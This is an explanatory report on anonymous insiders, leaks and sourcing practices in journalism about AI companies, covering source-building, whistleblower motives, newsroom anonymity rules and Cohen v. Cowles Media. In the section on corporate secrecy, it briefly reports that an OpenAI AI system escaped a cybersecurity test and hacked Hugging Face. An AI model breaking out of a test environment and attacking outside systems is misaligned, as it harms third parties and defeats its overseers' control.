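# Anonymous insider sources and leaks in reporting on AI companies

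## Insiders, leaks and the companies they come from

Reporting on artificial intelligence companies depends heavily on unnamed insiders. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor, director or investor with non-public knowledge of a company. Insiders become anonymous sources when they talk to a reporter who knows their identity but agrees not to publish it. This practice has long been common in business and political journalism. It is especially important in AI because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and outsiders have few other ways to learn how they build them.

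On 20 May 2026, *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (Wang, 2026), an article by the news agency Reuters, reported that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, would file confidentially within weeks for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The article used a typical attribution, "a source familiar with the matter told Reuters on Wednesday". The source also said that OpenAI hoped to list as early as September.

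The phrase "familiar with" means that the reporter has good reason to think the source would have heard about events from the people directly involved, according to *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (Willison, 2023), a guide by a software developer who once worked for *The Guardian*. The reporter knows who the source is, and an editor probably does too. The wording is singular, so Reuters had one source, not two. The reader cannot tell whether that person worked at OpenAI, at one of its banks or for an investor, whether the person had seen a document or only heard talk, or what the person stood to gain.

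Counting articles does not help much either. *The Wall Street Journal* had the story first, from "people familiar with the matter", and an early Reuters item by Shetti repeated it with a warning that Reuters could not verify it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) relied on one person, who asked for anonymity "because the information isn't public". Isaac and Metz's *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, in *The New York Times*, cited two people. The four newsrooms had their own sources, but readers cannot tell how many people they spoke to in total. It may have been as few as two, so the reports may offer weaker corroboration (support for a claim from a second source or document that does not depend on the first) than they appear to.

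On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quoted its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". The September date proved less reliable. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 20 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held. The source may still have described the plan accurately, because a company can change its plans after a story appears. Any report of what a company intends to do has this weakness.

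### The companies and the outlets

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It is now a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and a nonprofit formally controls it. Sam Altman is its chief executive. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and is part of his rocket company SpaceX. This report also mentions Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller firm, because Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs it and took several colleagues there.

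The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business, publishes an unusual amount of material from inside AI companies. In July 2026, it reported that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users seven months later than planned, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally. *The Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* cover the companies as business news, *The New York Times* and *Wired* cover them more broadly, and the news site Axios publishes short items quickly. *The New Yorker*, a weekly magazine, covers them rarely and at great length. Reuters does its own reporting and also relays other outlets' stories to newspapers and broadcasters around the world, which can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) relayed a report from The Information based on a single person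 with knowledge of the arrangement.

### Why so much stays inside

Private ownership is the most obvious reason. A company whose shares trade on an American exchange must publish audited accounts and report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A private company owes most of that information only to its investors. As of June 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion but had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making, ABC News noted. So when the company missed internal targets for revenue and user growth, the public learned of it from a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which Chivers (2026) summarised for the news site Semafor in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*.

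The products are hidden too. A laboratory trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. The public learned that OpenAI had finished the initial development of a model codenamed Spud because Palazzolo and Efrati, two reporters at The Information, found out what Altman had told his staff. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they had no access to the model.

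AI companies have few legal duties to tell the public when something goes wrong. Insiders have some say in what the public learns about safety incidents, so Nolan (2026) slightly overstates the case in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, a *Fortune* article arguing that AI laboratories alone decide this for now. In July 2026 OpenAI itself revealed that one of its AI systems had escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The alarm among OpenAI's employees came out through reporting two days later, when The Information published a story on why the episode had worried them.

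Outside evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, could help fill the gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what they may publish, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies' stated concern is trade secrets, which is reasonable because an evaluator with deep access to a model sees things that a competitor would pay for. However, companies can also use a clause that protects trade secrets to withhold embarrassing results.

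Share offerings partly change this situation. In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all moving towards the stock market within months of each other (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). A confidential filing reveals little at first, because the SEC reviews the draft in private and the company publishes it only when a sale is near. Anthropic announced its plans on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October, which put it ahead of OpenAI in the race to list, according to Primack (2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). Anthropic (2026) then announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion, with trading due to start on 19 November.

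Reporters can now find facts on a company web page that they would once have needed a source for. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in twelve months. An investor can sue over a false number in a prospectus but cannot sue an anonymous "person familiar with the matter".

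Google and Meta are listed companies and have published accounts for many years, but those accounts contain almost nothing about how an unreleased model behaved in testing or who objected to its launch. Going public may also give employees another reason to keep quiet. Unpublished information about a listed company can move its share price, so an employee who leaks it has to consider insider-trading law as well as the employer's rules.

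### A small industry

Insiders at AI companies have often worked together before. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later sued it, and lost in May 2026. That same month, according to the newsletter This Week in NLP (2026), Anthropic leased all the computing capacity at xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, making Musk's company a supplier to a competitor.

Staff also move freely between companies. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who had all come to Thinking Machines from OpenAI, went back to OpenAI together. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure, The Information reported. An OpenAI executive gave its account in a public post, while an unnamed person relayed what Murati had told her staff. OpenAI has also hired so many people from Meta that Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, raised the subject at her first all-hands meeting, according to two current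 employees who spoke to Huang, Woo and Palazzolo for *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, The Information found, and Apple has sued, accusing some of them of stealing trade secrets.

The firms also have financial ties. Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest investor and takes a share of its revenue. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley worked on OpenAI's draft prospectus, and Anthropic names the same two banks as contacts for its own. Each bank therefore had confidential business with two rival companies. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), their rivalry may have brought on the generative AI boom sooner.

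The Information described the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic working together in Washington in July 2026, while the US government was finishing its rules for advanced models. At one point the two companies also came close to an agreement to test each other's systems for weaknesses, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

It is hard to guess where a story about an AI company came from. A reporter may learn a fact about OpenAI from an engineer there, a former employee now at Anthropic, an investor, or a friend who heard it at dinner. Two sources at different companies may have heard it from the same person. But because teams are small, a precise detail can narrow the possible sources to a few people, which gives them a reason to stay silent or keep their accounts vague.

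### Kinds of disclosure

People in the industry call almost any information that gets out a "leak". The cases are easier to tell apart by whether the company permitted the disclosure and who received the information.

A leak, strictly speaking, is the deliberate passing of non-public company information to an outsider without the company's permission. The information may be serious or trivial, and the motive may be conscience, vanity or a grudge. In spring 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published a blog post about its unreleased model Claude Mythos, and then some of the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. The Information (2026) called the code exposure a leak, as most people would, but it doesn't meet this definition because no insider had decided to reveal anything.

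An authorised leak is information that a company's leaders deliberately pass to a reporter while appearing not to be the source. Readers can rarely prove that a leak was authorised. When several senior executives left OpenAI within a month in 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quoted an unnamed source who praised co-founder Greg Brockman as "a founder in founder mode". Another source described the departures as an overdue clear-out of weak leadership. Those remarks suit the people who remained in charge, but they may have come either from someone told to make them or from an employee who believed them.

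Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, the board, a regulator or, when those fail, a reporter. Much whistleblowing therefore never leaves the company. Most leaks are not whistleblowing. An employee who reveals next quarter's product, for example, has not exposed wrongdoing or danger. The law forbids employers to retaliate for some whistleblowing, known as protected disclosure, but a person can blow the whistle in good faith without qualifying for that protection.

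A report to an outside safety evaluator can be hard to classify. If the company has hired the evaluator and approved the exchange, the report is ordinary work. If an employee sends the same material without approval, it is a leak by the definition above, though the employee may see it as whistleblowing to the people best able to judge the danger. An accusation of leaking can lead to dismissal. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that OpenAI dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

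Espionage is covertly taking secrets for a foreign government or a competitor. A reporter wants to publish the material, whereas a spy's employer wants to hide that it has it. Apple's accusation against its former staff is a civil claim about trade secrets, which is related to espionage but does not require a spy. Companies have a fair point that these cases can look alike at first, because a security team that sees an employee copy a file of model test results does not know whether the file is going to a newspaper, a regulator or a rival.

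### Promises to reporters and promises to employers

An insider who talks to the press has usually made promises to the company and also has an agreement with the reporter. That agreement has three common forms. If the insider speaks on the record, the reporter may publish what they say along with their name. If they speak on background, the reporter may publish the words but not the name, usually with a vague description such as "a current employee". If they speak off the record, the reporter may not publish what they say.

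Employers use contracts to limit what insiders can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal confidential information, such as an unannounced model's test scores. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even using only public facts. A former employee bound only by an NDA may still call a company reckless on the basis of its own press releases, but one who has also signed a non-disparagement agreement may not.

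Equity often gives such contracts their force. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn over several years. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, and at a fast-growing company it can be worth far more than their salary. People normally expect to keep it when they leave, so there was great anger at OpenAI's exit agreements, which until 2024 put vested equity at risk for those who refused to sign. Even without that threat, shares in a private company are hard to sell. The usual opportunity is a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, so former employees who hope to take part have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

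## How reporters find insiders and win their trust

Employees who have signed NDAs and hold valuable shares have little reason to contact a newspaper, so reporters tend to approach them first, often long before needing their help.

### Finding people who would know

Nihal Krishan, who covered technology for the news site FedScoop, suggests asking which team at a company readers most want to know about and then looking for its current and former members. The advice appears in the National Press Foundation's *One Reporter's Advice* (2022), a summary of training sessions for journalists. At an AI company, a reporter needs someone in finance or an investor for a story about a missed revenue target, and a tester for one about hurried safety tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. The paper had eight sources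 familiar with the testing, including one who had tested the model o3, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a case list from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders with concerns.

Reporters can find insiders' names on the networking site LinkedIn, where people post their employers and job titles, but phone numbers are harder to find. Krishan gets contact details from two commercial databases, ZoomInfo and LexisNexis. Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) tells the inside story of OpenAI, also uses LinkedIn heavily. In *'Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell'* (2025), an interview for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, she advises reporters never to assume that somebody will refuse to talk.

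People who have just left a company are attractive sources because it can no longer fire them, their memories are fresh, and reporters can see on LinkedIn that they have left. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X gave *The Washington Post* accounts and internal documents for a February 2026 story about the chatbot Grok and sexual images. But what former employees know goes out of date quickly in an industry that releases models every few weeks, and some of them have a grievance or work for a competitor.

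Some insiders contact reporters first. Many technology reporters print a contact line under their articles, usually a username on the encrypted messaging app Signal, as *Fortune* does for Beatrice Nolan. A stranger can then choose when to write and what to write about, but the reporter has to find out who the stranger is and how they know what they claim.

### From a first talk to a regular source

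When somebody answers, Krishan begins by asking to talk off the record, which carries little risk for either side. The employee can find out what the reporter wants and end the conversation without having said anything publishable, and the reporter learns whether the person was in a position to see anything. If the talk goes well, the reporter can ask later to use part of it on background. Krishan calls the process a "slow burn".

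The four reporters in *One Company, One Beat*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, also describe winning trust slowly. None of them covers an AI laboratory, but the companies they cover are at least as guarded. Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon for *The Washington Post*, found that charm and a glass of wine didn't win over staff who knew the company's record of retaliating against leakers. She did better with groups of employees who shared a specific complaint, and she met people at happy hours and over coffee because they are less honest with a reporter on the phone. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for *The New York Times*, gets in touch with some contacts only every four or five months, and he says that calling people only when things are bad never really works.

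Low-stakes contact of this kind lets the employee test the reporter. If the employee passes on a harmless detail and the reporter keeps their name out of it, the employee has some evidence, which a promise alone could not give, that the reporter will do so again.

A good source can also suggest the next one. Reporters commonly end a conversation by asking who else was present, and an introduction from a trusted colleague is better received than a message from a stranger. But friends tend to know the same things, so sources found this way can add little corroboration. Krishan has also gone through employees' relatives and close friends, some of whom can show a reporter internal documents. The employee may not have agreed to any of this, and Krishan warns that it needs great care.

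Hao keeps a spreadsheet for each long investigation, listing every source, whether she has contacted them, whether they replied, her notes, and sometimes the terms on which they spoke. With hundreds of sources, she could easily forget who spoke on background and who spoke off the record, and a single mistake could get someone fired. The spreadsheet is also dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could identify every source in it.

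Employers make it harder for reporters to find insiders and win their trust. Ryan Blaney, a privacy lawyer who spoke at the same training as Krishan, said that more and more companies use AI tools to monitor staff communications, including messages to journalists. Hao pointed out in an interview with Carole Cadwalladr that many technology workers also depend on their employer for healthcare and their right to stay in the country.

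### Hao and OpenAI

Hao began with official access to OpenAI. In 2019 the company let her spend three days in its offices for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*, the first by any journalist. She was early in her career, and she says in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026) that she got the assignment because OpenAI did not yet seem important enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter.

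Hao expected openness from a nonprofit that advertised its transparency, but the staff controlled what she saw and whom she met. In her first meeting, with Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another. Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao had thought the question was easy, and his pause led her to ask harder ones.

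The resulting profile, published in 2020, argued that OpenAI's public story no longer matched what it did. Hao thought she had been "quite nice". She later learned that Altman had emailed the staff to say that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should do good work and prove her wrong rather than start a public fight that would draw more attention to it. OpenAI stopped talking to her, and Hao says it blacklisted her from ever interviewing its people again. The Nation (2025) reports that the silence lasted three years, and that OpenAI later invited her to interview employees at its San Francisco headquarters for her book and then withdrew the invitation.

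Hao was alarmed at first to be cut off, and wondered whether she had misunderstood the job. Her mentors told her that when a company cuts off access, a reporter has to find another way to get information. She interviewed more than 250 people for *Empire of AI*. The email suggests how such reporting works, since a message to all staff normally reaches an outsider only if a recipient passes it on.

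Hao still favours contact with the people she writes about. She says she regrets not knowing, early in her career, how to write a "no surprises" email, which tells the subject what a story will say before it runs. She now recommends making it as thorough as possible, partly because it helps in managing difficult sources. She told Big Think, an online magazine, that OpenAI had not responded to the book, although Altman alluded to it in a post just before publication.

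### What access costs, and what doing without it costs

A company that cooperates can offer reporters interviews with its leaders, early looks at products, accurate figures and attributed quotations, and it can also stop providing them. Hao argues that reporters who depend on such favours come under pressure to repeat the company's account, and that the pressure grows as the news business weakens, because publications need scoops to attract readers and subscribers. Her own experience complicates the argument a little, because Brockman's silence, perhaps the most revealing moment of her visit, happened in a meeting that OpenAI had arranged.

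Reporting through staff is slow and expensive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on their *New Yorker* profile of Altman and spoke to well over 100 people, Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Few newsrooms can pay for that, and Hao has seen many colleagues leave journalism for technology companies' communications teams. Staff also see only part of a company. An engineer may know that a test went badly without knowing why the executives went ahead. People who agree to talk may also be unhappier than those who don't, and a company can fairly complain if an article relies only on such people.

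Companies can retaliate against the reporter too. Edward Niedermeyer, one of the four reporters in the CJR article, questioned a Tesla battery-swap programme in 2015, and Tesla attacked him in a blog post. He took the post as a signal for the company's supporters to go after him on social media, and abuse followed. An anonymous source told him that Musk had drafted the post himself.

The better reporters try to use both official access and insiders. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, says that a good reporter should be able to work with a company and also get stories without its help. Barnes never asks Disney to make someone available. He tells the company what he is writing and says he would love to hear its side, but that the story will run either way. Farrow spoke to Altman about a dozen times, for many hours, while he and Marantz gathered accounts from people around him. Some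 material stayed out of the article because Altman persuaded Farrow that it would be sensationalist even if true.

### Why insiders talk

*Why Talk to Journalists*, a journalist's essay for people who work on AI safety, describes sources' behaviour as hard to explain. It lists the motives the journalist has noticed: attention for one's work, trading tips and gossip, steering the discussion (including by running down rivals), a sense of power over a boss, something like therapy, obligation, and status. A reader objected that this was cynical and that there is nothing mysterious about people who talk from a sense of duty. The journalist largely conceded the point, replying that journalists are cynical in general and that some sources do have altruistic motives.

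*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where information was missing, they gave a range instead of guessing, so "57–67%" means that 57% of cases certainly fit and another 10% might.

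At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but few had only that. At least a third bore a grudge and 27% had a financial motive, even though rewards were rarely available. A source can have both a grudge and a moral motive, so resentment alone doesn't give a reporter reason to disbelieve them.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
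| Financial motive | 27% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The most important finding for journalists is that half of these whistleblowers first told someone inside their organization, and most of those later went outside it. Outside reports include those made to regulators and other bodies as well as the press, so the figures do not show how many people went to a reporter. They suggest that employers might prevent some leaks by dealing properly with internal complaints. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report.

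The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only well-known whistleblowers whose reports got through. This probably explains why so few sought anonymity, since famous whistleblowers have usually been named publicly. Whistleblowers also have an interest in describing their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the top motives. Still, the motives of someone who reports fraud are weak evidence of why someone would leak a product launch date.

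AIWI, by contrast, tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, which it says is more than all the named cases it has documented over nearly a decade. It describes the 16 that it classes as safety-related, of which seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. The number of insiders behind a story ranges from one to more than 30. A single Meta employee was the source for Reuters' report on a policy that allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, while the largest group, workers at xAI, told *Business Insider* about users' requests for child abuse material.

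AIWI selected these cases, and its categories are loose. One of the 16 is about delays to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which has little to do with safety. Another, about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics, relied largely on named leaders of nonprofits, and several others drew on government officials rather than company staff. AIWI also credits the stories with many of the events that followed them. Meta confirmed that its chatbot document was genuine and revised it, which is strong evidence that the story had an effect. French police raided xAI's offices days after the *Washington Post* story, but that left little time to prepare a raid in response to it. Neither collection shows what share of insiders prefer to stay anonymous, because one is skewed towards famous people and the other excludes named insiders by design.

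### Should safety staff talk to the press?

*Why Talk to Journalists* argues that people who work on AI safety should talk to reporters much more than they do. Many of them hope to influence companies, policymakers or the public, and news stories reach all three. The essay's example is a CNN article about a suicide linked to ChatGPT. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told CNN that the leading companies were rushing to release products, which connected the death to a wider argument about competition and safety. The author adds that if careful people stay silent, company spokespeople and opponents of regulation will supply the quotes instead.

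The essay also addresses people inside the laboratories, some of whom justify working there by saying that they could blow the whistle one day. The author thinks whistleblowing is so difficult that, at the worst moment of their career, a person who has never spoken to a journalist will probably find a reason not to start, and so recommends some low-stakes practice now.

Sources usually worry about being misquoted. The essay argues that this happens less often than people fear, that an experienced specialist is safer than a junior reporter, and that a misquotation may be acceptable if the article is better overall. Critics have a stronger objection, which is that a reporter can select accurate quotations to support a misleading story, so even a reporter committed to saying only true things can mislead readers. A source can keep a recording as a safeguard, but the recording is also evidence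 against a source who needs to stay anonymous.

The advice is riskier for current employees than the essay suggests. A conversation about public research may be harmless, but a company investigating a leak will look at who has been in touch with reporters, and an employee who has spent a year practising will have left more traces. AIWI instead tells insiders to see a lawyer before they speak up. The essay's author also has an interest in the matter, as a journalist who needs sources. The argument still holds for outside researchers and former staff, who have less to lose. For someone at a laboratory, a sensible compromise might be to get legal advice first and then get to know a reporter without discussing anything confidential.

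### Speaking by name in 2026

When Farrow and Marantz began reporting on Altman, people were very wary of being quoted. By the time they finished, Farrow told The Verge, sources were openly discussing Altman's honesty, and board members were using words such as "pathological liar". Altman's account had also changed. He said the behaviour came from wanting to please people and avoid conflict, and that he had at least partly moved past it.

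Farrow blames most of the earlier silence on cowardice. He has worked with national security sources who faced prosecution and with traumatised victims of sexual crimes, and he thinks rich and well-known people in Silicon Valley risk little by comparison when they talk. That may be fair to investors and former directors, but less so to an engineer whose savings are in unsold OpenAI shares.

The shift towards openness was also limited, because people had become blunter but only some of them had agreed to be named. In the interview Farrow names a former board member, Sue Yoon, who spoke on the record of Altman's "fecklessness". But he does not name the prominent investor who said Altman had not been punished enough after his return in 2023, or the former director who called the board that fired Altman "very JV", meaning amateurish.

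On 28 July 2026, a much larger number of insiders, from several AI companies, published a statement under their own names called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which at least one signatory gave as a reason for concern.

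*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Google engineer Robert O'Callahan wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement. He rejected the suggestion that signatories were hyping their products or hoping for rules that would shut out competitors, though he could vouch only for those he knew.

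Signing the statement took less courage than leaking does. It contained no confidential information, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* also quotes a statement from OpenAI accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their own bosses. Open criticism of an employer is still much less common. When Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly objected to the company's subpoenas in 2025, AIWI described such criticism as rare.

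Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Their comments were not obviously riskier to make than the named ones. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager also at Anthropic, signed a comment calling the industry's course "insane and suicidal", and Swante Scholz of Google wrote that his own company might be making a catastrophe more likely.

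Reporters can use the list to find sources, though its organisers may not have intended this. It contains hundreds of names with employers and often job titles, and some of those people have already explained what worries them. A reporter who wants to know how Google's safety researchers see their employer can start with the list instead of searching LinkedIn from scratch.

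## Agreeing the terms of anonymity

An insider should agree with the reporter on how information will be used before handing it over, because afterwards the insider has little left to bargain with. The usual labels aren't enough, because people use them loosely. An engineer who says "this is off the record" may only want to keep their name out of the story. Another who agrees to speak on background may assume that nothing they say will appear in print. *Best Practices*, from New York University's Ethics and Journalism Initiative, therefore advises reporters to withhold a name only when both sides clearly understand the terms.

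In a careful conversation, the reporter and the source may settle details that the labels leave out, such as whether the reporter can quote the source or only paraphrase, whether the reporter can repeat the information to others to check it, and how the article will describe the source. At an AI company, the description can matter almost as much as the name. "A person who tested the model" may narrow the source to a team of ten, whereas "a person familiar with the testing" could be almost anyone who works there.

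Some disputes arise because the source tries to set terms too late. By custom, both people must agree to the terms, so a source who says "that was off the record" at the end of an interview is making a request, which the reporter can refuse. Many reporters grant it anyway to keep a useful contact. If each side honestly remembers a different agreement, the reporter should call the source before publication, because the source could lose a job. Under the 2014 ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, reporters should "be cautious when making promises" but keep the ones they make.

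### Who else learns the name

Reporters who promise a source anonymity usually still have to share the name with a manager or editor. At the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, a manager must approve the use of an anonymous source in advance. Under the rules of AP (2024), the manager must know who the source is and has the same duty as the reporter to protect the name. *The New York Times* requires at least one editor to know. Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* reports that the paper's standards editor, Philip Corbett, told staff in a memo that he made occasional spot checks, and that some desks attached a note to each story recording which editor had discussed the sources.

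Reuters' *Standards & Values* is looser about when an editor must know the source's name: a reporter must give it to a supervisor who asks on legitimate editorial grounds. But it is clearer about who made the promise, because it describes the source's agreement as "with Reuters, not with the reporter".

These rules protect readers against a reporter who invents a source or trusts the wrong one. They also mean that more people could let a name slip, and an insider may not realise that the reporter will tell an editor. The insider can reasonably ask about this at the start.

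Occasionally nobody in the newsroom knows the source's name. Potter's *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, a University of Wisconsin guide, gives the example of *The New York Times* receiving parts of Donald Trump's tax returns in an unmarked package. The sender of such a package has no agreement with the newspaper, and the newspaper cannot weigh the sender's position or motive.

### The written rules compared

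| | When a source may be anonymous | Opinion and personal attacks | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | The information is vital and available no other way, and the source is reliable and well placed | No anonymous opinion or speculation | A specific description, the motive when relevant, and how the reporter got any leaked documents |
| Reuters | The information is credible; a single anonymous source is for exceptional cases | No separate test in the basic sourcing rules | As much context and detail about the source as possible, and what Reuters does not know |
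| *The New York Times* | The information is newsworthy and the paper cannot report it any other way | Direct quotes only rarely, when pivotal; no anonymity as cover for a personal attack | The source's stake in the matter and a specific reason for anonymity |
| SPJ (2014 code) | The source may face harm and has information not available elsewhere | No separate rule | Enough to judge reliability and motives, and why the source is anonymous |

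AP's conditions for granting anonymity, set out in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, start from the value of the information, whereas SPJ's, in *The Whistleblower Project*, start from the danger to the source. A banker who reveals the date of a share offering and would face only embarrassment if named might therefore satisfy AP's conditions but have a weak claim under SPJ's. *Using Confidential Sources*, from the American broadcast editors' association RTDNA, is stricter still. It reserves the practice for stories of "overwhelming public concern", which would rule out anonymous sources in much of the business coverage of AI companies.

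Since 2004 the *Times* has refused anonymity to people who want cover for a personal or partisan attack. In March 2016 it began requiring a department head or deputy to approve most uses of anonymous sources, and every anonymous direct quote (Poynter, 2016). Corbett's memo describes what editors should ask about a source's stake, such as whether a company had fired the person. The reason for anonymity should be just as specific. iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy* quotes one suggested wording: "because the company has threatened to fire workers who speak to the press".

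Written rules are poor evidence of what newsrooms do. The *Times* made its 2016 changes after wrongly reporting, based on an anonymous source, that one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting had posted openly about jihad on social media. Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor, who handled readers' complaints, said that it often failed to apply its existing policy of using anonymous sources only as "a last resort" (iMediaEthics, *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect ‘Integrity’*). AP can dismiss staff who break its rules, while SPJ has no such power because its code is voluntary.

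SPJ members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. The revision, the first in 12 years, addressed source transparency among other subjects, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

### When a newspaper breaks its promise

In 1982 Dan Cohen, a Republican working with Wheelock Whitney's campaign for governor of Minnesota, offered reporters court records about the other party's candidate for lieutenant governor. Reporters from two newspapers promised him confidentiality. Their editors decided to name him anyway because they thought a campaign's attempt to damage its opponent was itself news. In at least one case this went against the reporter's judgment, according to Wiki Law School's *Cohen v. Cowles Media (1990)*. Cohen's employer fired him, and he sued the newspapers.

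A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation plus $250,000 in punitive damages from each paper, according to Quimbee's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co*. An appeal court removed the punitive damages because Cohen had not proved fraud. Minnesota's Supreme Court then overturned the compensation too. It held that contract law did not suit a promise of this kind, and considered promissory estoppel instead. Under that doctrine, a court can enforce a promise without a contract if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, the other person did act, and breaking it would be unjust. But the Minnesota judges thought using the doctrine against a newspaper would violate the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech and the press.

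The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1991). The majority reasoned that promissory estoppel applies to everyone in Minnesota, so newspapers have no special exemption, and that any effect on truthful reporting was "incidental". Justice David Souter, dissenting, gave more weight to the public's interest in the name, since voters could learn something about the campaign from it. The Court sent the case back to Minnesota, whose court enforced the promise in 1992 and awarded Cohen damages, according to LSD.Law's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co*.

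The decision gives an AI company's employee limited protection. It permits states to enforce such promises but does not require them to. A jury may also have to decide whether the reporter made a promise at all, as American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel* stresses. If the insider insisted on disappearing messages to hide the contact from the employer, the evidence of the agreement disappears too. Cohen sought money for a lost job and reduced earning power. The Court distinguished his claim from one that uses a broken promise to get around the strict requirements for libel, so a source who has suffered only a damaged reputation would find it harder to win. If a company identifies its employee from its own records, the reporter has kept the promise and the employee has no claim against the newspaper.

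Cohen waited ten years for his damages. Reporters probably have a more immediate reason than the risk of damages to keep their word. Farrell writes in a position paper for SPJ's ethics committee that other people with important information may refuse to talk to a reporter they cannot trust.

### Reading an attribution

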